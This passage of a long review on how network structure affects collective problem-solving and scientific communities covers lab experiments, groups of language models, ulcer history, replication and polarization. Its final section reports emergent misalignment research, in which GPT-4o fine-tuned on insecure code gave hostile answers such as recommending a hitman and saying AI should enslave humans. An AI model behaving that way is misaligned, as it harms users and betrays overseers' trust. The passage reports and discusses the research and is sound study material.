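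This explanation is plausible, and it agrees with the island models, where separation also helped most when choices were hard to reverse. But the experiments also differ in other ways that could matter. Derex and Boyd compared a complete network with three pairs, while Mason and Watts compared eight networks with equal numbers of links. Contact came late in one experiment and was constant in the other. He and colleagues report that Mason and Watts gave a further explanation, which is that people copied their neighbours only partially and imprecisely. That left more variety in the well-connected groups than there was among Lazer and Friedman's exact copiers. Neither experiment changed one of these features while holding the others fixed, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

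The two findings are also compatible as they stand. Shorter routes can speed up a search in a network of fixed density, while a complete network still suppresses variety that a later stage of the work needs.

### Collecting facts and interpreting them

Shore and colleagues gave groups of 16 people a problem that required them to find evidence and work out what it meant. The players had 25 minutes to predict who would carry out a terrorist attack, what the target would be, and where and when it would happen. They could search a database for a new clue once a minute, pass clues to their neighbours and look at their neighbours' answers. Each player earned 15 cents a minute for every correct answer on record, but nobody learned during the game whether an answer was correct.

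The analysis covers 51 games with 352 people. The table gives Shore and colleagues' estimates for players in their first game, all with the same set of clues.

| Network | Links | Average number of times the group found each fact | Different theories proposed | Group's earnings per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cliques of four, with a few links between them | 28 | 4.0 | 35 | $3.92 |
| Four cliques arranged in a hierarchy | 27 | 4.1 | 36 | $3.66 |
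| Cliques partly broken up to make shortcuts | 29 | 4.2 | 41 | $3.56 |
| Ring | 16 | 4.8 | 41 | $3.26 |

The hierarchy did not differ reliably from the first network, but the shortcut network and the ring did in all three results. Comparing the first network with the shortcut network is especially informative because they have almost the same number of links. Close-knit groups wasted less effort on facts that somebody had already found, since members could see what their colleagues had. These groups also proposed fewer theories. Players in clustered positions copied more answers, and those who copied were more likely to copy wrong ones, although these comparisons between individual players are correlations.

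The modular networks earned more because this problem depended heavily on collecting clues. Where interpretation is harder than collection, losing six theories might matter more than avoiding duplicated searches. Shore and colleagues suggest that people who gather information should share the raw facts widely within their group but keep their working theories to themselves. For a research field, this would mean publishing data promptly and waiting longer to announce conclusions. Assaad's simulations support sharing evidence for a different reason, which is that sharing only conclusions spreads early mistakes.

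Much earlier experiments show how much such results depend on the rules of communication. According to Shore and colleagues, researchers at MIT around 1950 found that groups of five pooled information better in a star network, with one person at the centre, than in a complete network. But participants could use only one link at a time, so extra links mainly made it harder to know where to send a message.

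### Contact with breaks in it

*How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) varied how often group members could see each other's work. Groups of three had 17 rounds to look for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map, a problem with many good solutions that small changes cannot improve. Some players saw their partners' routes after every round, some after every third round, and some never. In another set of trials, players could save their own best route and reload it with one click.

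| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Groups that found it when players could save routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Without saved routes, groups with intermittent contact were significantly better at finding the shortest route than groups with constant contact, but not significantly better than groups with no contact. An isolated group counted as successful if any one of its three members found the shortest route, even though the other two never learned of it. If the three were equally able and succeeded independently, each member had only about an 18% chance of finding it. Average solutions were therefore worse in the isolated groups, while those with intermittent contact were as good as those with constant contact.

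Breaks in contact helped even the player with the shortest route. In the groups with intermittent contact, these players improved most in the rounds when they saw other people's routes, although all of those routes were longer than their own. A longer route can still contain a good stretch that the shortest one lacks, and after two rounds apart the other players' routes contained more of these stretches.

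The results with saved routes suggest caution in applying this finding directly to science. Saving raised the average quality of solutions, but players explored less because they kept returning to what had already worked. A break in contact is useful only if people spend it trying something new, and when players could save routes, the three kinds of group found the shortest route about equally often. Scientists can also go back to their earlier work, so in this respect they resemble the players who could save routes.

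### Contests among skilled people

Most of these volunteers were not experts, but Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, recruited 180 people with statistical skills for data-science competitions. In each trial, two teams worked on the same modelling problem, one in a network that spread information efficiently and one in a network that did not. The team in the inefficient network did better in every trial, both on average and in its best solution.

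Brackbill and Centola's participants searched differently from Mason and Watts's, which matters because their results appear to contradict each other. Brackbill and Centola's participants adopted only solutions that improved on their current one, as people do when they must show progress at every step. Mason and Watts's players were freer to try solutions that weren't improvements, so their well-connected groups could escape a poor local optimum. Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations had already shown that changing how members copy can change which network does best. Brackbill and Centola's result is therefore most relevant to researchers whose funders or employers expect steady improvement on a benchmark.

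In a field experiment published in 2015 as *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani had 733 people work on a bioinformatics problem. Some could see and reuse other entrants' solutions during the contest, and others worked in secret until it ended. Early disclosure reduced participation and effort, but average performance was higher because people concentrated on the approaches that were working best. Those who worked in secret tried a wider range of approaches and had more varied results.

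This experiment includes incentives, which the laboratory games mostly leave out. People who must reveal their work early may have less reason to work, since a rival can improve on what they reveal and win. But secrecy makes many people spend time on approaches that others already know to be poor. Delayed publication could thus encourage exploration but lower average quality, which could suit a funder who needs one outstanding solution but would be bad for a hospital that needs every department to use a reasonably good method.

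### Groups of language models

He and colleagues also had language models play Mason and Watts's game, with 16 copies of one model in each of the same eight networks. By default, 7,677 of the copies' 7,680 opening choices were the exact centre of the map. The network then made no detectable difference to what they earned.

He and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions, telling each copy to choose its first point at random. Average payoffs rose by 9.4 points out of 100. Groups now got within a point of the maximum in 62–76% of games, depending on the difficulty of the map, up from 25–54%. Shorter routes also began to help, as they had for people, but the gap between the best and worst networks was less than 3 points and had disappeared by the final round. By then the models were on average only 2 to 3 squares apart on the map, compared with 10 for human players, who copied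 less.

Zollman's simulated researchers also needed different starting points. A sparse network has few differences to preserve among sixteen copies of one model. In this experiment, adding differences at the start was far more effective than rearranging the links.

Dhayalkar (2026) reached a more sweeping conclusion in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, which studied eight small language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The study measured how strongly each model believed a claim before and after receiving another's opinion, in more than 73,000 exchanges about 45 claims, some of them popular falsehoods. Populations of 12 models then exchanged opinions for eight rounds in complete, ring, star and small-world networks. Changing the network moved a population's final belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In simulations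 of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, populations of four of the eight models came to believe the false claims.

Dhayalkar measured consensus among models that had nothing to search and no experiments to run, so a sparse network could not help them by keeping a neglected option under test. Each model also received a message from only one neighbour per round, so members of a complete network received no more messages than members of a ring. The study shows that agreement among copies of one model can reflect a shared bias that rewiring the group will not remove. It does not establish whether separated groups of models would discover more.

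### From an hour in the laboratory to decades of research

Separation helped most when the group would later need something that its leading approach could not supply, and when people took only steps that brought an immediate gain. Close contact helped when the task was to collect facts. It also helped on the open map, mainly by saving time. Jonard and colleagues call the experimental evidence mixed. These differences between tasks explain much of the variation, but the map experiments of 2008 and 2012 gave conflicting results about cliques even though their tasks were similar.

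The strongest lesson for science is that people who can see a successful solution tend to copy it, and their group then tries fewer alternatives. This behaviour recurs across the tasks. The experimenters assigned the networks, so they can be fairly confident that contact caused it. In a real field, the same pattern could arise because researchers who already agree choose to talk to each other.

It is much harder to judge from games how much the behaviour harms a research field. In most of them, players saw immediately and exactly how good each solution was. This made copying safer than it is in science, where an impressive result may later turn out to be wrong. It also made reunion easier, because separated groups could tell whose solution was better. Derex and Boyd's players could learn to make any visible ingredient with a click, whereas a laboratory may need years to master another's technique.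 Derex and Boyd accept that small groups outside the experiment would lose knowledge and innovate more slowly, and they expect an intermediate amount of contact to be best.

The experimenter also decides when the game ends, and in a shorter game Derex and Boyd's connected groups would have outperformed the separated groups. Nobody knows how many years of research correspond to the experiment's 36 trials.

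Studies of working teams avoid some of this artificiality, but they are no more conclusive. *Patterns of ties in problem-solving networks and their dynamic properties* cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies of teams of 3 to 15 people, which found that teams with denser networks performed modestly better. Other studies it cites found that performance peaked at an intermediate density or was unrelated to density. Successful teams may form more links because they are successful, so such studies cannot easily separate cause from effect.

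None of the experiments tests the Zollman effect. In the map, remedy and route games, unlucky results could not lead a group to abandon a good option, so these games are relevant to the landscape models instead. An experiment on the bandit model would give volunteers noisy results about two nearly equal options. A computer could run the thousand trials in each round and show only the totals, but recruiting enough people would be difficult. If human groups of ten differed as much as Zollman's simulated ones, where 97% of cycles and 89% of complete networks chose correctly, experimenters would need about 155 groups of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than 3,000 volunteers, compared with Derex and Boyd's 144.

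## Evidence from real research communities

Nobody assigns scientists to networks as experimenters assign volunteers, so historians and data analysts have to compare whatever communities scientists happened to form.

### The search for bacteria in the stomach

Zollman's 2010 paper begins with the history of peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the 1870s, doctors had two explanations for them: excess acid and bacterial infection. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant species well. In Zollman's account, researchers reasonably trusted this large study, stopped working on bacteria and spent decades on treatments that reduced acid. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and in the 1980s he and Barry Marshall showed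 that they cause most ulcers, work for which they shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

The story fits the bandit model closely because one misleading result reached everybody and ended work on the better option. Zollman suggests that the bacterial theory might have been accepted sooner if Palmer's study had been less widely read or less convincing.

This explanation holds only if researchers were working on bacteria in the early 1950s. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether they were. They searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcers. They found 184 and obtained 162. They then searched the full texts for words containing "bacter" or "spiroch" (for spirochetes, a type of spiral bacteria) and read each passage. Only four papers mentioned bacteria as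 a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. By contrast, 145 papers mentioned acid.

A broader PubMed search found a similar pattern. "Bacter" appeared in the records of 10 out of 2,579 papers on peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, and 13 out of 3,251 from 1954 to 1964. That is 0.4% in both periods, so interest did not visibly fall after Palmer's study. Most of the ten earlier papers were not about bacteria as a cause of ulcers.

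Most researchers had already abandoned the bacterial explanation before Palmer's study, so the study cannot have been the reason. Radomski and colleagues describe several developments that probably contributed. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their findings. Edward Rosenow, one of these early researchers, thought that ulcers came from infections around the mouth and recommended removing the infected tissue, which proved dangerous and impractical. In the 1940s, surgeons began treating ulcers successfully by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Ulcers also became so common among soldiers in the Second World War that many doctors blamed stress.

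The search covers only English-language papers in PubMed, which has few records from the early 1940s, and it cannot show when or how the decline began. Something like Zollman's mechanism could have operated earlier, since researchers who tested the wrong bacteria got discouraging results and turned to treatments that seemed to work. However, a historian who used this as evidence for limiting communication would have to show that the field gave up because those results spread too widely.

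Radomski and colleagues doubt that philosophers will easily find a replacement for the ulcer case. The new case would need a community that pursued the better theory and then dropped it mainly because misleading results reached everyone. Communities rarely drop a better theory outright. More often they split over it, and the controversy keeps both theories alive. A widely read study also has more potential critics. In 1940, two researchers warned that the kind of stain Palmer later used was unsuitable, and Palmer cited their paper. The bandit model leaves out this advantage of wide communication, because the researchers in it never question how others obtained their results.

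The Greek doctor John Lykoudis began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not get the results published and was eventually fined for continuing. He kept the better treatment in use for years, but the rest of the field ignored him and learned nothing from it.

The bandit model does not depend on the ulcer case, and its mechanism may still operate in science. But the ulcer case was the best-known historical example of the Zollman effect, and without it there is much less reason to think the effect is common.

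### Who confirms a finding

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) collected 51,292 published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene. They compared these claims with data from a programme in which robots had tested thousands of drugs on cells. A claim counted as replicated if the robots' data showed a change in the same direction. This happened for 55.6% of claims, compared with 50.3% when the researchers matched claims with results at random.

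Danchev and colleagues studied the communities behind 2,493 claims that more than one paper supported and for which the robots' results held across different experimental conditions. For each claim, they measured how unevenly the papers were distributed among their authors, using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if everyone contributed to the same number of papers, and it rises if a few people contributed to most of them. They call communities with high values centralised.

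The odds that a claim from the most centralised community replicated were 0.36 times the odds for the least centralised (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48). If a claim from the least centralised community had a 75% chance of replicating (odds of 3 to 1), a claim from the most centralised would have a 52% chance (odds of 1.08 to 1). Centralisation remained important after Danchev and colleagues adjusted for the amount of published support, the prominence of the journals and how much the drug's effect varied between experiments.

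This is good evidence that several papers by overlapping teams are worth less than the same number by independent teams. Pairs of papers with a shared author agreed about a drug's effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for pairs without one. But the measure records only authorship, so two laboratories that follow each other's work closely still count as independent if they have no authors in common. The study therefore supports independent replication, which is compatible with sharing every result.

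False claims may also make communities look centralised. Suppose one team reports an effect that does not exist, and three other laboratories look for it, find nothing and do not publish. The literature then contains only the original team's papers, so the community looks centralised because the claim is false. Danchev and colleagues found that when a claim was first confirmed by a team that overlapped with the original one, the community that formed around it was more centralised. They suggest that close-knit groups discourage outsiders from studying a claim or reporting what they find. The same pattern would appear if outsiders tried to reproduce false claims, failed and did not publish.

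Replication does not guarantee that a claim is true, either. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, a simulation of how scientists choose between models, found that a community can repeatedly confirm a result without converging on the truth. The robots' data reduce this problem because they came from outside the communities that made the claims, but the robots used methods typical of the field and could share some of its errors.

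### Leading scientists and large fields

Leading scientists usually have both many contacts and much authority, so it is hard to tell which of the two shapes a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003. They compared 3,076 narrow research areas in which these scientists had worked with similar areas whose leading scientist was still alive.

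After a star died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the area, while people who had never written with the star published 8.6% more. The increase among these non-collaborators was largest for influential work, with about 38% more papers in the most cited 1% and almost no change in the number of rarely cited ones. Most of the new contributors had previously done little work in the area, and they drew on different literature.

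Few of the stars could have kept these people out directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 served on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and another three edited journals. The increase was larger after the deaths of more eminent scientists, and Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge them. This is evidence about authority, which can vary independently of the number of links in a community.

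In research areas that had lost an especially eminent scientist, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 14% where co-authorship networks were loosely knit and 7% where they were tightly knit. The difference was not statistically significant, and Azoulay and colleagues present it as a correlation. If the difference is real, it counts against close-knit groups, because they kept out people who brought useful ideas from elsewhere. Citations also measure how much attention the new work received, which doesn't show whether it was right.

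New ideas can be hard to notice in large fields even without a dominant figure. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. It counted a paper as disruptive if later work tended to cite it without citing the earlier papers it had built on. Its model predicts that 49% of papers are disruptive in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, 27% in a field with 10,000 and 13% in a field with 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields.

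Chu and Evans think that readers who cannot keep up rely on famous papers to make sense of new ones, and that when many new ideas arrive at once, none of them can get much attention. Their results are about the size of fields, but size also affects who learns from whom. Somebody who reads 200 papers a year covers 20% of the output of a field that publishes 1,000, and 0.2% of one that publishes 100,000. In the larger field, two researchers may have read almost none of the same new papers but all of the same famous ones. Bala and Goyal's farmers were in a similar position when each could see only a few neighbours and the royal family. Researchers in a large field may therefore learn too little from each other's new results while all relying too heavily on the same old ones.

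Dividing a large field would not necessarily make it more inventive. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans suggest that small fields may explore until they find a productive set of ideas that lets them grow. They found that size mattered even after they accounted for the passage of time, but could not rule out other causes. A low share of disruptive papers is also not always a bad sign, since a field that has found the right theory will mostly build on it.

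### AI tools and the range of topics

Researchers may also converge on the same topics because they use the same tools. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; later accepted by *Nature*) examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. A language model identified 310,957 of them as using AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations.

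Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and calculating how widely samples of papers spread. Samples of AI papers spread 4.63% less widely than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

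The first result does not establish that science's focus has contracted, although Hao and colleagues describe it that way. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and adding a narrow group of papers to the literature does not reduce the range of the rest. Science as a whole narrows only if AI projects replace work that would have been more varied. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. They found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plentiful data, so those areas may attract both AI tools and many researchers.

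Together, the two results fit poorly with the view that less contact leads to more exploration, because AI research had less of both. Kitcher's isolated researchers also crowded onto one method, and scientists drawn to the same large data sets might likewise duplicate each other's work. Hao and colleagues report some evidence of this. Among pairs of papers that cited the same earlier work, the closest pair that did not cite each other was closer in topic than the closest pair that did. But there were about ten times as many non-citing pairs, so the closest of them would tend to be closer anyway.

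Two 2026 papers partly support these findings. *When AI Meets Science* covers 46 fields from 1960 to 2024 and also finds that AI-based research is concentrated in fewer topics. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* finds that research using AI tends to be more novel and more highly cited, though this depends on how scientists use it. The two results are compatible. If a hundred teams each apply the same new method to a different protein, every paper may combine things nobody has combined before, even though the papers together cover few topics.

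The effect may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes settings where AI has directed attention towards less-explored areas. It also summarises models by Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages scientists to refine what they already know, and only highly capable AI encourages more novel work. Hao and colleagues drew most of their data from the decades before large language models, and they call their results for the newer tools preliminary.

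### Hard problems and divided fields

Comparing modular fields with well-connected ones could mislead even if an analyst could measure the links in a hundred fields and knew which fields had reached the right answer, because a hard problem can itself divide a field. When results are ambiguous, each school can keep its own methods, start its own journal and stop reading the others' work. In the following invented example, modular fields do as well as well-connected ones on easy problems and better on hard ones.

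| Type of field | Right answer on easy problems | Right answer on hard problems | Right answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well connected | 36 of 40 (90%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Modular | 9 of 10 (90%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |

Overall, the modular fields appear to do 16 percentage points worse, but only because most of them work on hard problems. An analyst who ignored difficulty would recommend more contact, which would make the fields with hard problems less reliable.

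Adjusting for difficulty would solve this if difficulty could be measured separately from the field's performance, but division can make a problem look hard. A well-connected field might settle a question in five years, while a modular field takes fifteen because its groups repeat each other's work. An analyst who judges difficulty by how long the dispute lasted will count the question as hard and compare the modular field with fields whose problems really are hard. Its fifteen years may then look respectable, and the adjustment will hide the delay that division caused.

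Success can create links within fields as well as within teams, since a discovery brings people to the same conferences and leads them to cite the same papers. It's also often unclear which fields have succeeded. In 1970, ulcer researchers largely agreed that acid was the main problem, and an analyst would probably have counted their agreement as a success.

A natural experiment could avoid some of these problems. It would need an event that changed who communicates with whom in some fields but not in similar ones, for reasons unrelated to the research problem or the field's progress. The event would also have to leave funding, staff and leadership largely unchanged. The timing of a star scientist's sudden death is unrelated to the state of the field, but the death removes a leader as well as that leader's connections.

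Political conflict can cut links between researchers more widely. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines the NIH's investigations of researchers during those tensions, which affected some fields more than others. It compares publications by field in the United States and China with those in other countries, before and after 2018. The tensions did not arise from the difficulty of the science, so this comparison comes closer to testing the effect of fragmentation itself. But investigations can deprive researchers of time and funding as well as colleagues, and publication counts do not show whether a field chose the better theory.

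A cleaner case might be a storm that cancelled the main annual conference in some fields but not in others. Researchers in the affected fields would lose a chance to meet but keep their money and their leaders. They could still read each other's papers, though, and one missed meeting might change too little to detect. Detecting an effect as large as Zollman's would require as many fields as an experiment would require groups of volunteers, and the analyst would have to know whether the lost links had left each field sparse or modular. The study would then have to follow the fields until the right answers became clear, which for ulcers took about three decades after Palmer's study.

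## The assumption that rival theories can be scored on one scale

Doctors who blamed acid for stomach ulcers and doctors who blamed bacteria could both judge a treatment by whether the ulcer healed and stayed healed. Their theories had commensurable outcomes, meaning results that supporters of every rival theory would score on the same scale. Bandit and landscape models assume that outcomes are always commensurable. When they are not, researchers who have worked separately may be unable to tell which of them succeeded.

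### What late agreement requires

In both kinds of model, researchers know what the options are. In a landscape model, even an untried approach is a string of digits that anyone could write down. Every result is also the same evidence for everyone, so a success with a new treatment raises its odds by the same factor whoever sees it. Success is measured by a single number, such as a recovery rate or a height on the landscape, so anyone can rank any two options.

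Suppose again that one triangle of researchers has given up on a new treatment while another triangle uses it successfully, and that somebody now links them. The researchers who gave up will switch only if all of the following happen:

1. The other triangle's results reach them.
2. They understand what the other triangle did and measured.
3. They believe the results.
4. They regard what the other triangle measured as a reason to prefer one treatment.
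5. Enough results arrive to outweigh their own earlier evidence.

In these models, a link between scientists only delivers results. The models assume that recipients understand the results, believe them and consider them relevant, so enough good data will always persuade them.

The less relevant the results are to what researchers care about, the more results they need to change their minds. Suppose the researchers who gave up think there is a 20% chance that the new treatment is better, each success multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. If the treatment succeeds 60% of the time, they need about 20 results on average before they favour it. Now suppose they care only about survival, while the other triangle mostly records pain and only one result in five concerns survival. They then need about 100 results. If none of the results concern survival, no number of them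 will change the researchers' minds, so extra links will not help.

People must also interpret results in nearly the same way. In Assaad's simulations, a result that should raise a belief from 50% to 60% might raise one researcher's to 62% and another's to 58%. On hard questions, over 100 rounds, differences this small made some researchers increasingly certain that a true hypothesis was false.

### Incommensurability and partial overlap

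Kuhn and Feyerabend each introduced the idea of incommensurable theories in 1962. According to PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, they borrowed the word from mathematics, where it means having no common unit of measurement. Kuhn's original idea covered differences in what scientists mean by their terms, what they perceive and the standards they use to evaluate theories. Of these, the differences in standards matter most for late agreement.

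According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn thought that rival paradigms have no common measure because each has its own set of problems, concepts and methods. One of his examples was the chemistry of Lavoisier, who defended the oxygen theory, and Joseph Priestley, who defended the phlogiston theory. A chemist who thought that chemistry should mainly explain why metals resemble each other, as the phlogiston theory did, could accept all of Lavoisier's measurements and still deny that his theory explained the resemblance.

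This disagreement is deeper than the one in the earlier calculation about accuracy and simplicity. In that calculation, every scientist gave accuracy some weight, so an improvement in accuracy led part of the community to change sides. A scientist who gives a criterion no weight will never change sides because a theory improves on it.

One reply is that rival standards rarely differ completely. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* describes Kuhn's later, more modest position, in which incommensurability is a local failure of translation between some of the terms that two theories use. Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, likewise defines it as incomparability "or limited comparability". If researchers share most terms and some standards, they can use those to compare the theories. Chemists on both sides of the phlogiston dispute could weigh a substance before and after burning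 it. The phlogiston theory implied that it should lose weight, but some substances gained weight. The chemists could see that this was a problem for the theory without first agreeing on the purpose of chemistry.

Partial overlap in standards may therefore be enough for agreement, although agreement will take longer, as it did when one result in five concerned survival. But the schools may agree on the worse theory. If they share only one standard, they will tend to converge on whichever theory does best by that standard, even if it does worse on everything else either school cares about. This risk is greatest when the shared standard is just the easiest thing to measure.

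### Camps that share all their data

Researchers may also disagree because they distrust each other's results. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) begins with a dispute over Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Most doctors think symptoms that persist after a short course of antibiotics are after-effects or have other causes, and cite controlled trials in which longer courses did not help. A minority believe the infection can persist, and cite animal studies in which the bacteria survived treatment. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same papers, but one side regards its opponents as quacks, and the other suspects its opponents of serving industry. Their standards of evidence may also differ, since the minority relies more on clinical experience, but O'Connor and Weatherall wanted to know whether distrust alone could keep a community divided.

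They modified Zollman's 2007 model so that agents trust evidence less when it comes from somebody whose beliefs are far from their own. Let d be the difference between two agents' beliefs that the new option is better, and let m control how quickly trust falls as d grows. As long as md is below 1, the rule works out as a weighted average:

new belief = (1 − md) × (belief if the evidence were fully trusted) + md × (old belief).

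Once md reaches 1, the agent ignores the other's evidence. With m = 2, this happens when their beliefs differ by 0.5.

Suppose a supporter with a belief of 0.6 tests the new option ten times and gets seven successes, which raises their belief to 0.88. The table shows how a sceptic responds to the same ten trials. The first row is O'Connor and Weatherall's example, and the second changes only the sceptic's starting belief.

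| Sceptic's belief at the start | After the trials, with full trust | After the trials, with m = 2 | Difference from the supporter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

With full trust, either sceptic would now start testing the better option. With m = 2, the milder sceptic is close to testing it, but will give the supporter's next results only 14% of their full weight. The stronger sceptic has moved towards the supporter, but the supporter has moved further away, so the sceptic will ignore the supporter's later results unless the supporter becomes less confident.

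O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of 2 to 20 agents, always in a complete network. Across all their settings, 40% of communities agreed on the better option, 10% agreed on the worse one, and 50% split permanently. These percentages depend on the settings chosen, and a community counted as split even if only one member held out, but no community in this model splits permanently without distrust. Stronger distrust also left more agents with the false belief. When the distrust parameter m was 1 or less, every community eventually agreed, but agreement took two or three times as long. Mild distrust might therefore usefully prolong diversity, as missing links do in Zollman's simulations, though O'Connor and Weatherall did not test this.

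These camps form although everybody receives everybody's data, so adding links cannot reunite them. Letting groups work apart before they compare results is also risky in this model, because waiting strengthens one group's evidence but makes the other group less willing to believe it. In the earlier two-triangle example, one triangle had given up on the new treatment with odds of 5 to 1 against it, and the other did best to wait until its own evidence favoured the treatment by 50 to 1 rather than 3 to 1. With m = 1.2, the triangle that gave up would give the other's new results 30% of their full weight if they met at 3 to 1, and 2% if they met at 50 to 1.

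Trusting everyone equally does not fully solve the problem, because some sources mislead, such as the company in Holman and Bruner's model. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest judging sources by whether their data persistently differ from most other people's, not whether one agrees with their conclusions. They also suggest that independent researchers, whose beliefs lie closer to both camps, could review the evidence.

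### Sharing predictions and sharing support

In the combustion simulations by Hallgren and colleagues, groups can stay divided even though no agent distrusts another. Agents weighing the phlogiston theory against the oxygen theory can share predictions (what they expect to observe if a given theory is true) or support (how strongly they favour one theory over the other).

The phlogiston and oxygen theories both predict that a burning material takes up gas, but the phlogiston theory predicts that the remaining solid will lose mass, while the oxygen theory predicts that it will gain mass. In the simulated world, it gains mass. Eight agents observe only the gas and eight observe only the mass, so only the second group sees evidence that clearly separates the theories.

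When agents shared predictions but kept their support private, the mass observers came to favour oxygen. The gas observers came to favour phlogiston, probably because the model's version of the phlogiston theory makes slightly more precise predictions about gas. When the agents also shared their support, both groups favoured oxygen. The mass observers' opinion hardly changed, because their own evidence was already strong.

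In another experiment, all 24 agents learned to favour phlogiston before the evidence changed. Four could then observe the new evidence fully, while the other 20 could barely detect it. The 20 came to accept the oxygen theory by the end of the simulation only if agents shared support. Sharing predictions alone made them switch even more slowly than no communication did, probably because the four informed agents were also correcting the phlogiston theory's predictions about mass. The other 20 then had a version of the theory that no longer failed when they made their own weak observations.

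This suggests that schools can exchange results for years, each absorbing them into its own theory, without getting closer to choosing between theories. But sharing support helped here because the agents with the strongest evidence were right. If they had been wrong, sharing support could have spread their mistake, as yes-or-no statements did in Assaad's simulations.

Hallgren and colleagues also compared networks. Agents with weak evidence changed their minds fastest in the complete network and the wheel, and more slowly in a network of two close-knit groups. In the ring, their support for oxygen was still rising when the simulation ended. Agents in this model do not choose their experiments, so missing links only slow the spread of information and cannot keep agents testing a neglected option.

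All agents in the model recognise the same three observable quantities, agree on what each theory says and score the theories by the same rule. The gas observers lack information about mass, but they would not dismiss it as irrelevant. Hallgren and colleagues state that they do not model groups with incompatible vocabularies, so the model does not go as far as Kuhn's incommensurability. The simulations instead show how a community can stay divided even when its theories are commensurable.

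### A shared score that misleads

A scale that everybody accepts can still rank theories wrongly. The simulated scientists in *Nothing Deceives Like Success* build theories as small neural networks and judge each theory by how well it fits the data collected so far. The modellers know the whole simulated world, so they can also measure how well each theory fits the rest of that world. In 2,301 simulations, the scientists consistently overestimated their theories' success, and the overestimate was larger in more complex worlds.

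The simulations varied how strongly scientists preferred to copy theories that looked successful. A stronger preference improved the worst theories, made the best ones considerably worse and slightly lowered the average. An automatic search looked for the social habits that maximized apparent success. It selected a strong preference for theories that looked successful and the most flexible theories available, which can fit both real patterns and noise. Compared with randomly chosen settings, the settings it chose later ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success and the 32nd for actual success.

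If separated groups reunite and everyone adopts the theory that looks best, they may therefore discard a better one. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* suggests that some fields might do better to develop parallel systems of understanding, even incommensurable ones. The simulations give only indirect support for this, because all the simulated scientists use the same kind of theory and the same measure of error. The results show that one score can be a poor guide on complex problems, but not that a field without a shared score would do better.

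### One finding in three alignment frameworks

A 2025 finding offers a way to test how far frameworks in AI alignment share a scale. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, first released in February 2025. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as recommending a hitman to someone unhappy with their husband and asserting that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code,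 for a purpose such as teaching.

Agent foundations is the largely theoretical study of what goals are and how a very capable agent could reliably keep to the right ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are closely associated with the field, discuss the finding in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider it minor good news, because if bad behaviours go together, good ones may too, so relatively weak AI systems may be more useful than they had expected. But they think it matters little for superintelligence. The model's concept of goodness probably differs from real goodness in ways that would be disastrous if a superintelligence pursued it, and a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it.

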